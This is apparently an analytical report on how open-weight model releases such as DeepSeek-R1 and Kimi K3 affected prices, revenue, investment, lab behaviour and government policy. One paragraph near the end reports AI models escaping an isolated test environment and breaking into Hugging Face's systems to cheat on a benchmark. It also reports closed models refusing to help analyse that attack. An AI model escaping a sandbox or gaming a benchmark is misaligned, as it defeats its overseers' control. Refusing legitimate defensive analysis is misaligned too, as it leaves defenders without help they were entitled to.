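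The fast period is easier to reconcile with borrowing. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied everything it had learned in the meantime, with much more compute. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as the product of two years of research. All the large-scale work on Muon and latent attention was published during those two years, so some of the accumulated improvements could have come from open developers. They could equally have come from OpenAI's own staff, and the extra compute would explain part of the jump either way.

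The curve's shape may also be partly an artefact. OpenAI used a small set of text from its own codebase, and the philosopher Toby Ord has questioned whether the bend is real. Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December. Kaplan (2026) remarked in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that labs rarely share such data. However, such a curve shows only how much a lab's base models improved, not which methods improved them.

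### How much published recipes are worth

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the two main kinds of improvement, better recipes for building models and better training data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe, including its architecture and optimizer, and a public collection of training text, then trained small models on different combinations. Over the six years, better recipes cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3.7, an efficiency gain of about 24% a year. Better data cut it by a factor of 12, a gain of about 51% a year.

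Open-weight developers usually publish their architecture and often their optimizer, but rarely their data. If the same proportions held at the frontier, these developers would be sharing the less valuable part. Many of the recipes in the experiment also came from closed labs and universities, so open-weight releases account for only part of the factor of 3.7.

The proportions may well be different at the frontier. Patel and Han think better architectures matter mainly because they make very large training runs possible, which an experiment on small models can't measure. They also think careful data selection may matter less for large models. The experiment also left out post-training, the stage where GRPO is used and where OpenAI made most of its progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

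A dated record of the methods each closed lab tried and kept would answer much of this question. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of its own algorithmic progress, but Anthropic had them removed from the published report.

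## Prices, revenue and investment after major open releases

A closed lab can lose customers to an open model even if it ignores the model's methods. Ball is right that open weights deter investment only if those losses reduce the leading labs' revenue and the labs then spend less on their next models. Customers have clearly moved to open models, but a drop in revenue or spending is much harder to find.

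### What a free model costs to run

Stratechery pointed out that free weights save a company the cost of research but not the cost of running the model, which rises with sales. If a dollar's worth of answers costs 50 cents to generate, a company with $100 million in sales spends $50 million running the model.

The price of a token is a poor guide to the price of a finished job. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) lists what it cost to run several models on the same set of tests, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

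| Model | Access | Price per million output tokens | Cost of the whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $50 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $25 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $30 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $15 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $6 | $640 |

Kimi K3 wrote about 130 million output tokens on the tests, roughly twice the median for other models, so using it instead of Sol saved 29% rather than half. It was also less than half as fast. The cheapest model in the table is closed, so a lab can face low-priced competition without any open weights. DeepSeek-R1 had earlier held a much larger price advantage, at $2.19 per million output tokens when OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview.

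Open weights add another kind of competition, because other companies can host the same model and undercut its developer. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) compared open-weight developers' prices with the cheapest outside host's price for the same model. If that host's price is close to the cost of running the model, Moonshot typically kept about 19 cents of each dollar for research and everything else, and DeepSeek about 10 cents. Alibaba kept 83 cents, so outside hosts don't always force the developer's price down.

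Customers who run the weights themselves take on the hosting work. In a survey of 1,411 developers for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), infrastructure or computing costs were the most commonly named obstacle to using open models, at 27%.

### Customers who switched

The best public data on switching come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many models. Taboga estimated weekly use there. The third column covers only the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

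| Week beginning | All tokens | Leading labs' closed models | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% |

The closed labs' share barely changed in the year after DeepSeek-R1, then fell by almost two thirds in six months. Kimi K3 can't explain much of the drop, because Moonshot unveiled it only four days before the last week in the table. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, the five most-used models on OpenRouter that July came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.AI. Meanwhile, use of the leading labs' closed models nearly tripled.

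A share of tokens is also very different from a share of revenue. A study cited by Taboga put average mid-2025 prices at $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. At those prices, closed models with 23% of the tokens would collect about 70% of the revenue if open models had the rest. Zhang and Zhang estimate that Anthropic earned more on OpenRouter than any other developer in 106 of the 116 weeks they could measure up to May 2026.

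Axios describes companies using cheap models for routine coding, summaries and customer service, and saving expensive ones for their hardest problems. One AI investor expected open models to eventually handle 95% of companies' queries. Closed labs would lose heavily if the remaining 5% brought in only 5% of the revenue, but hard problems could bring in a much larger share.

Price seems to have a clearer effect on demand when the models compared are similar in capability. When Zhang and Zhang compared such models, a 10% lower price went with about 7% more market share, and their other methods gave figures of up to about 23%. *State of AI* (2026), OpenRouter's study of 100 trillion tokens, found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use, but it mixed expensive, capable models with cheap, weak ones.

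The release of DeepSeek-R1 didn't set off a price war. Between 20 January and 16 March 2025, Zhang and Zhang counted 17 price cuts among 246 paid models on OpenRouter, eight of them by DeepSeek and Meta. Prices changed less often than usual in those weeks, although the models that had been most expensive relative to DeepSeek's became 9% cheaper on average. Mozilla reports that in August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level.

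OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers, who can change models easily. A bank with a long contract, or someone who uses ChatGPT on a phone, is less likely to switch. The shift to open models is therefore probably smaller across the whole market than on OpenRouter.

### How an event study works

Share prices can react to a release long before revenue does, because they reflect what investors expect companies to earn. An event study measures how far a share moved beyond its usual relation to the market. In the standard version, which *The Price of Permission* (2026) applies to a different question, researchers take roughly a year of daily returns from before the event and fit the line

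expected return = α + β × market return.

Here α is the share's usual drift and β is how strongly it moves with the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return, and researchers add up these returns over the days around the event.

Nvidia's shares fell by 17% around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and by 4.6% around the release of Kimi K3. The S&P 500 fell by 1.5% each time. If we assume, for illustration, that Nvidia's β is 2 and its α is zero, we would expect its shares to fall by 3% in both cases. The abnormal return would then be −14% for DeepSeek-R1 and −1.6% for Kimi K3.

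Researchers also have to choose a date for each event. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) applies the method to 29 model releases and lists R1 under two dates, its release on 20 January 2025 and the American market's reaction a week later. It finds that the shares most sensitive to AI news outperformed the least sensitive ones around these releases. However, it pools open and closed models, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of openness.

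### DeepSeek-R1 hit chipmakers and Kimi K3 hit its nearest rivals

Taboga's October 2026 paper compares price changes around two releases. The changes are raw, with no adjustment for β.

| | DeepSeek-R1 (24–27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
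| OpenAI (futures) | No data | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | No data | −1.8% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |
| Z.AI (listed as Zhipu) | No data | −35.1% |

DeepSeek said the final training run for R1's underlying model cost $5.6 million, while outside estimates for GPT-4 were around $79 million. The two figures aren't fully comparable, and analysts later doubted DeepSeek's, but investors took DeepSeek's figure to mean that AI would need fewer chips. Kimi K3 was released without a similar claim about cost. Taboga thinks investors saw its release as adding one more supplier at existing prices, which was worst for the companies with the most similar products, such as Z.AI, which had offered the highest-scoring open model until then.

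If that reading is correct, open releases do the most financial damage to other open-weight developers. Frontier labs seem to have suffered much less, though the evidence on them is poor. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares, so Taboga used futures traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, where low trading volumes can distort prices.

Taboga doesn't attribute any of these changes to a release. Both windows fell during earnings season, and the July one also overlapped with a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Moonshot had only promised K3's weights at that point and published them ten days later, so investors were reacting to a strong new competitor and a promise of weights at the same time.

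### Chips, clouds and models

A chipmaker's sales depend on how many answers people want and how much computing each answer takes. If a new method cuts the computing per answer to a third, demand for chips falls by two thirds when the number of answers stays the same, but rises by a third when it quadruples. An open release that only lowers a lab's profit margin leaves the computing per answer unchanged, so any extra use increases demand for chips.

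AI use seems to rise as prices fall. Zhang and Zhang found that coding agents used 41,000 tokens per request in March 2026 and 118,000 in October, while the price of output of a given quality fell. They couldn't establish that the lower price caused the increase.

Cloud companies can gain from open models because customers rent computing power to run them. But Taboga notes that the big cloud companies also own stakes in closed labs. Amazon and Alphabet have invested in Anthropic, and Amazon and Microsoft in OpenAI, so a release that brings them hosting business can also reduce the value of those stakes. A developer that sells only access to its model has no hosting business to make up for lost sales. The largest labs fall between these two cases because many of their customers also pay for the software around the model, reliable capacity and a company they can hold to a contract.

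### What bond yields did

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) examines government bonds instead of shares. The study, first posted in December 2025, covers 23 open and 24 closed releases between late 2022 and August 2025. It measures how yields, the interest rates that investors earn on bonds, changed from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. Because many of these windows overlap, the study estimates the effects of all the releases together and assumes that these effects add up.

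After closed releases, the yield on 30-year US government bonds was 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points below its trend. After open releases, it was 0.11 to 0.15 points above. The difference between open and closed releases was statistically strong, but the rise after open releases was only borderline significant and disappeared in some checks. A model's quality, its distance from the frontier and, for open models, its country of origin didn't explain the pattern.

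It isn't clear why yields would move this way. They tend to rise when investors expect faster growth or when companies borrow more. An open model might lead many ordinary companies to borrow to build their own AI systems. In that case, open releases would increase investment in AI, though not necessarily at the frontier. Björkegren mentions this as one of several possible explanations and doesn't choose between them. The results for technology shares were too imprecise to help identify the right one.

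The estimates are also suspiciously large. If each of the 23 open releases had raised yields by 0.11 to 0.15 points, together they would have added 2.5 to 3.5 points to an interest rate that was a little over 4% for much of the period. Closed releases would have had to cancel all of that. It seems more likely that something else about the timing of releases accounts for part of the pattern. Even if the estimates are right, an extra 0.15 points on $10 billion of borrowing costs $15 million a year, which wouldn't change a leading lab's plans.

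### How fast a closed model loses value

Zhang and Zhang first published their model of AI investment in January 2026, and added data from OpenRouter in a December revision. They treat a trained AI model as a machine that never wears out but loses value as better ones appear. Customers choose according to capability and price. If prices stay the same and rivals keep improving, the model's market share shrinks at a yearly rate of

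θ × (1 − s) × g,

where θ is how strongly customers respond to capability, s is the model's own share and g is how fast the frontier advances. With their estimates (θ = 2.74, s = 1.6% and g = 1.03), the rate is 2.78. Because the decline compounds continuously, the model keeps e^(−2.78), or about 6%, of its share after a year.

The pattern on OpenRouter was close to that. The typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks and over 90% within a year. Newer models from other developers took about four fifths of the lost share, and price cuts on older models accounted for almost none of it. The researchers didn't separate the newer models into open and closed, so these figures don't show how much of the loss open models caused.

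They do calculate the pressure from open models on its own. If every closed lab stopped improving and only the free alternative advanced, each closed model would lose share at the rate

θ × s₀ × g,

where s₀ is the free alternative's share. With s₀ at 19%, a closed model loses about 41% of its share in a year. Between early 2024 and spring 2026, the capability gap between the best open model and the frontier roughly halved. In the model, a gain of that size raises s₀ to 39%, and the yearly loss then grows to about 66%.

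These figures are rough because, in the OpenRouter data, s₀ also covers free versions of closed models and obscure models that the researchers couldn't identify, while many paid open models count as ordinary competitors. Still, the economic model shows that a free alternative can take a lot of business from a closed model without matching it.

A lab's incentive to replace its model depends on how much more it would earn with a new one. Suppose three equal closed labs each have 27% of the market and a free alternative has the remaining 19%. Under the formula, a sizeable upgrade (0.3 on the capability scale) raises one lab's share from 27% to 46%, a gain of 19 points. If the free alternative is stronger and has 39%, each lab starts with 20%, and the same upgrade raises one lab's share to 37%, a gain of 17 points. The stronger free model therefore reduces the gain from upgrading by about an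 eighth, based on unrounded shares.

In jessicata's pricing model, an open model that stayed behind left the gain from upgrading unchanged, and in the argument from Aghion's work it could increase the gain. Zhang and Zhang's model supports Ball, though the effect is modest. They prove that a competitor's improvement lowers the value of a lab's own next improvement whenever the lab's market share is below a threshold, which is 68% at their estimates. But this assumes the size of the market is fixed. If cheap open models made the market a seventh larger, for example by getting more companies to use AI, the gain from upgrading would return to its original level.

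Market growth matters even more for recovering training costs. Suppose a new model is earning at a rate of $1 billion a year four weeks after launch. By Zhang and Zhang's estimates, its revenue from then on is worth about $400 million if the market doesn't grow, and $1.2 billion if it grows as fast as OpenRouter did, roughly twelvefold in a year. On OpenRouter, the typical frontier model still on sale after a year had lost 91% of its token share but only 8% of its revenue.

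A lab also carries data, methods and infrastructure from each model to the next. Zhang and Zhang estimate that a lab's lead in capability shrinks by about 40 to 50% a year, far more slowly than the market share of any one model. This helps explain why labs keep investing in models that are out of date within months. It also means that an open release reduces the return on frontier research much less than the return on the model it competes with.

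### Revenue and spending since the releases

The largest technology companies kept spending after DeepSeek-R1. On 7 February 2025, eleven days after Nvidia's shares fell, a Bloomberg column cited by Zhang and Zhang put the year's investment plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $325 billion. Taboga notes that Nvidia's quarterly revenue grew from $44 billion in the spring of 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Quarterly revenue reached $115.8 billion by November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*.

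Anthropic grew faster still. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that the company's revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Anthropic had also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, so open models had clearly not stopped investment at the frontier.

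The same report contains some numbers that fit Ball's view better. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, compared with 144% in the second, and the company went from an operating profit to a loss of $567 million. Kimi K3 came out two weeks into the third quarter. Growth also slowed in dollars, with quarterly revenue rising by about $5.4 billion after a rise of about $6.8 billion in the second quarter. But growth of 144% a quarter would multiply revenue 35 times in a year, so it had to slow down soon with or without K3. Anthropic mainly blamed the loss on expensive short-term computing contracts, which suggests that the problem was a shortage of chips rather than weak demand.

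A shortage of chips makes it hard to see how much business a closed lab loses to open models. If Anthropic has enough chips to serve only 100 of the 130 customers who want its model, it can still serve 100 after 20 of the 130 switch to Kimi K3. Once it can serve all 130, the same loss means 20 fewer sales. The effect Ball predicts could therefore appear only after the shortage ends, even if customers have already switched.

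Estimates of total computing power can't settle this either. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Most of that slowdown came before R1. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year...* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Both series end before Kimi K3 came out. They also combine chips that serve customers with chips that train new models, and open releases could increase the computing power used for serving while reducing the amount used for training.

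### What a fair comparison would need

Anthropic's growth since R1 doesn't show whether open releases helped or hurt it. Without them, it might have earned $14 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $20 billion. To narrow that down, we need a comparison case that open models affected less but that otherwise grew for the same reasons.

One option is to compare revenue from different uses of the same closed model. Kimi K3 was as good as any closed model at designing web pages, but Mozilla reports that it was well behind Claude Fable 5 at professional knowledge work. If Anthropic's revenue from these two uses grew at similar rates until July, and web design revenue then grew more slowly than knowledge work revenue, K3 would be a plausible cause. Anthropic would have to publish its revenue by type of work, and the comparison would need to account for other companies' releases that summer.

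That still wouldn't separate the effect of open weights from the effect of a good, cheap competitor. It would help to study a developer that changed its policy on weights for reasons unrelated to the market. Alibaba's return to open weights with Qwen 3.8 may be an example, because Stratechery suspects that a speech by Xi Jinping in favour of open AI prompted it. If so, researchers could compare how much business closed labs lost to Alibaba when its weights were open and when they were closed, after adjusting for model quality.

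Ball's argument concerns what labs spend on new models as well as their revenue. Testing the spending claim requires each lab's training and research budget before and after a release, separate from what it spends on serving customers. It also requires some record of what the lab had planned to spend, because a budget that doubled after a release might have tripled without it.

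## How closed labs and governments respond to open releases

An open release could change the speed of frontier progress even if nobody used the weights, because rivals and governments react to it. Labs keep their research budgets and plans private, but their release dates, prices and safety policies are public, as are most government decisions. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3 have provoked the strongest reactions so far.

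### OpenAI after DeepSeek-R1

On 28 January 2025, eight days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the model was impressive for its price and added, "we will pull up some releases". The post, which BGR reprints in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* (2025), is the clearest public statement from the head of a closed lab that an open release changed the lab's schedule.

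OpenAI released a reasoning model called o3-mini three days later, but it had planned to do so anyway. According to BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?*, OpenAI had said in December that the model could be out by the end of January. On 17 January, three days before R1's release, Altman wrote that the final version was ready and would come out in a couple of weeks. It came out exactly two weeks later.

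OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, on 2 February, and its large model GPT-4.5 on 27 February. It hadn't announced a date for either before R1, so Altman may have meant one of them. But both must have been close to finished by 28 January, and nobody outside OpenAI knows when it would otherwise have released them.

Releasing a finished model early advances only the public frontier. It could delay the next model slightly, because the chips that serve customers aren't available for training. Nothing OpenAI did in those weeks shows that it developed its next model faster.

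The price of o3-mini is slightly stronger evidence that OpenAI was responding to R1. It cost $4.40 per million output tokens, 63% less than o1-mini, and OpenAI let people use it for free in ChatGPT. R1 cost about half as much. However, OpenAI had already presented o3-mini as a cheap model in December and had been cutting prices for years, so R1 may have had little effect on the pricing.

R1 led OpenAI to show users more of its models' reasoning and to release open weights. R1 showed all of its reasoning, while OpenAI showed only a brief summary. In a Reddit question session on 31 January, Altman credited R1 with persuading OpenAI to show more, which it began doing the following week. A closed model that displayed its reasoning could have had the same effect. In the same session, Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source (AFP, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is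 ‘on the wrong side of history’*, 2025). He also said that changing this wasn't OpenAI's highest priority, and OpenAI didn't release its open-weight gpt-oss models for another six months. It is hard to see how a closed competitor would have prompted that release, but gpt-oss widened access without advancing the frontier.

### The price cuts of summer 2026

American labs cut their prices several times in the five weeks after Moonshot published Kimi K3's benchmark scores. The August price changes below come from *Kimi涨价、OpenAI降价* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

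| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July | Anthropic | Launches Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5 |
| 30 July | OpenAI | Cuts GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest current model, by 80% and the mid-range Terra by 20% |
| 13 August | Google | Launches Gemini 3.7 Flash at half its predecessor's price |
| 21 August | OpenAI | Cuts GPT-5.6 Sol by 20% for input and 33% for output, for three months |
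| August | Anthropic | Cancels a 50% price rise for Claude Sonnet 5, due on 1 September |

The price war had started before K3, and at first the labs were mostly worried about each other. On 11 June, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026) reported that OpenAI was considering large cuts because it expected Anthropic to make some. But Semafor described customers who were already saving up to 95% by keeping the expensive models for complex tasks and giving most other work to cheap open ones.

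Opus 5 came out eight days after K3's unveiling, far too soon to have been built in response. Its training data runs to May 2026, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. The Next Web's *Claude Opus 5 matches Fable on coding at half the price* counts it as Anthropic's fourth model in under two months, so K3 isn't needed to explain a July release. Anthropic could have lowered the price at the last minute in response to K3, but it had another reason to offer a cheaper model. Fortune (2026) reported that business customers had complained of large bills because Fable 5 used so many tokens.

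OpenAI attributed its July price cuts to efficiency. Its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that Sol, working under human direction, helped cut serving costs by 20% by rewriting some of the software that runs the models. Sol's experiments also made token generation over 15% more efficient. If both gains applied to Luna in full, serving it would cost about 30% less. A saving of that size would cover Terra's price cut but not Luna's 80% cut. OpenAI mentions other savings without giving figures, so the rest could have come from those or from a thinner margin. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) explains the cuts as an attempt to keep customers who were switching to cheap Chinese models.

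The price cut to Sol on 21 August looks most like a response to K3. Sol was OpenAI's flagship and K3's closest competitor, and OpenAI had left its price unchanged three weeks earlier. On the test set that Taboga reports, K3 had been 29% cheaper to run than Sol. The cut reduced the cost of running Sol by between a fifth and a third, after which K3 would be at most 12% cheaper and could be 6% more expensive. Moonshot had also narrowed the gap by charging over 3.5 times as much for K3's output as for its predecessor's.

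A closed K3 would have put less pressure on prices, for two reasons. First, Moonshot was already turning customers away, so it couldn't have taken many more from OpenAI by itself. Open weights let other companies run K3 on their chips, which Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution described to Scientific American as an amplifying effect. Second, many American companies that wouldn't send their data to a Chinese company's servers can run K3 on their own hardware or rent it from an American host. OpenAI cut Sol's price 25 days after the weights came out, when these alternatives existed. The timing fits the idea that openness mattered, but a single date is weak evidence, and OpenAI again gave efficiency as its reason.

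There is even less evidence on development. No leading lab is publicly known to have started or shortened a training run because of K3. Anthropic's speed-up began in October 2025 and OpenAI's faster progress in pretraining began in early 2026, so K3 did not start either one. It may have kept them going, but we would need to see the labs' internal plans to know.

### When a rival's model is a reason to relax safeguards

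Labs can also speed up by taking fewer precautions, and several have reserved the right to do so if others do it first. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer.

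The 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a similar clause. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because it would then be adding little to the risk. If it did so, it would also acknowledge how large the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. Under Google DeepMind's vaguer framework of February 2025, the company's adoption of its own protocols could depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

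None of these clauses distinguishes between open and closed rivals, but the reasoning behind them applies differently to each. Suppose a closed competitor launches a model that helps people make biological weapons. Once the competitor adds a filter, the danger falls again, and other labs can no longer use it to justify weaker safeguards. If the competitor had published the weights, people would still have their unfiltered copies. An open release therefore permanently raises the level of risk that a lab can compare its own models with.

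OpenAI reasoned this way about its own open release, gpt-oss. Before publishing the model, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and compared the result with existing open models. According to the model card, some of those models came close to that version on most of the tests without any such training. OpenAI took this as evidence that gpt-oss would add little to what people could already download. It didn't use the assessment to weaken the safeguards on its closed models.

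The clauses give the leading lab little help as long as open models trail. If OpenAI reaches a dangerous threshold in January and an open model reaches it in May, OpenAI can't cite the open model when it decides about safeguards in January. It could cite the open model in May, but for a system that is older by then. Kimi K3 provided little excuse either, at least for hacking, because the joint British and American test covered by Axios found it well behind other frontier models.

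OpenAI isn't publicly known to have used its clause. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy and dropped a pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic's closest competitors then were OpenAI and Google, which both keep their best models closed. So the best-known weakening of a safety commitment seems to have been a response more to closed rivals than to open releases.

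Commercial pressure can also shorten safety work without a change to written policy. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time testers got with new models from months to days. It mentioned Google, Meta and xAI as competitors, of which only Meta was then best known for open models. Under the racing argument, close competition among several developers should have this effect whether or not they publish weights.

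### Washington wants open models, but not Chinese ones

The Trump administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025, published six months after R1, called for a supportive environment for open-weight models. It said such models could become global standards in business and research, and that the United States should want those standards to be American. It let developers decide whether to release weights, and proposed making it easier for startups and academics to get computing power. A strong closed model from China wouldn't have led to this part of the plan, which is about models that people can download and build on. The plan fits the diffusion view best, since it treats open models mainly as a way to spread American technology.

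Parts of the same administration were trying to keep Chinese open models out. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) lists four attempts in 2025:

- The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List, which would have cut off American access to them without a licence.
- Two security agencies considered an official warning that would have discouraged companies from using the models.
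- The White House considered an order making American companies that hosted Chinese models guarantee their security and accept liability for any breach.
- Commerce drafted rules that used its powers over supply chains.

Officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked all four. Both the idea and objections to it kept coming back before K3. In June 2026, a government panel approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

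K3 then gave both sides a new argument. The day after its unveiling, David Sacks, an AI investor who advises the White House, wrote that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* describes this as a response to Anthropic, which had proposed five weeks earlier that the government be able to block frontier models that failed independent safety tests.

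Sacks's argument requires a strong Chinese rival but not an open one, and K3 was still closed when he made the argument. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported on launch day that developers couldn't yet inspect, change or run it themselves. Openness matters more for the reply to Sacks, because American regulators could block a Chinese company's paid service but can't recall weights already downloaded. That makes an approval rule less effective, though it would still cover the American labs that are actually at the frontier.

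If Sacks got his way, American labs could release new models sooner. Ball had complained that government delays use up the months in which a model earns the most, so faster approval would also leave the labs more money for the next one. An open Chinese release could plausibly speed up frontier progress this way, but K3's part in what followed is unclear. In August the White House settled on a voluntary framework that lets companies submit closed models for review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models and doesn't restrict them after release. One lobbyist told Axios that the framework was never going to suit K3, because it relies on companies that want to cooperate with the government.

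The push to restrict Chinese models lasted only a few weeks. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a New York Times report that senior officials debated sanctions and trade bans, then backed off for now after Silicon Valley objected. Openness made a large difference because American startups, cloud companies and chipmakers could run Chinese weights themselves, which gave them something to lose from a ban. If Moonshot had sold K3 only through its own service, few American companies would have depended on it.

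Ball's argument implies that a ban on open models would have sped up frontier progress by protecting OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. An anonymous source close to the administration told Axios that leading labs or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied in a post on the company's website that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban, and wrote that one would shield American AI companies from competition without addressing his main worries.

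In his post, Amodei says his greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for conquest or repression. He considers openness irrelevant to that fear, and thinks the most dangerous model might be trained in secret for the Chinese army. To address this threat, he wants tighter controls on chips and distillation, both of which would also hold back his competitors. He thinks openness matters only to his second fear, misuse by criminals and terrorists, because nobody can withdraw the weights once they are released.

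The US government has acted mostly on chips. A White House official claimed that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips to build K3, but Nvidia's chief executive disputed this (Stan, *White House*, 2026). In mid-November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting such chips abroad. Data centres now need a licence to use advanced chips to provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Selling the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also requires a licence, with an exception for some American-owned buyers.

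The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule's purpose is to close a gap in existing chip restrictions, and doesn't mention open weights. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, links the rule to a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting chips to China. A closed Chinese model of the same quality would have given Washington just as much reason to act. But most of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, so if the rule works, it may also reduce the number of strong open releases.

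### Who signed the industry letter

On 24 July, while officials were still debating a ban, 25 companies and organisations published a letter asking the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. None of them sold access to a closed frontier model, according to *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* in Tom's Hardware. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, but Anthropic didn't sign. Willison reports 235 signatories by 2 August and credits Microsoft with organising the letter.

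Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that a company's position on open weights tends to follow from how it makes money. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power. Together AI, Fireworks AI and Baseten charge customers for running open models, and DoorDash, another signatory, uses an open model. Lambert's newsletter business, Interconnects AI, also signed the letter. The letter may still be right, but because of these interests, the number of signatures is weak evidence on whether open weights are good for AI progress.

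Google's and OpenAI's decisions to sign are harder to explain, because cheap open models threaten their sales. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI and Anthropic as wary of open weights. But signing required little of OpenAI and Google. Both release open models while keeping their best ones closed, and the letter contains no call to publish anything. It also treats unlawful copying of closed models as a legitimate concern. Nothing suggests that either company changed what it was building.

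The letter in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) makes a case close to the diffusion view. Its signatories argue that American leadership depends less on any one frontier model than on AI reaching every part of the economy. They want startups and universities to build on advanced models without paying to train them, and they expect competition to encourage innovation. They don't discuss who would pay for the next frontier model, which leaves Ball's argument unanswered.

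An incident that month supports their argument about security. OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to try to cheat on a benchmark. Closed models refused, on security grounds, to help Hugging Face analyse the attack, so it had to use open models on its own machines. Amodei agrees with much of the letter, including its points about access and competition, but disputes that openness will generally help defenders more than attackers. In biology, he fears that people could make a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence would take years.

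### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government has also been ambivalent about open releases. In July, Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at an AI conference in Shanghai. A week later, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that China was apparently considering export restrictions that would include open-weight models.

The draft that China's commerce ministry published on 16 October was milder. It covers 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and it would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. The ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse.

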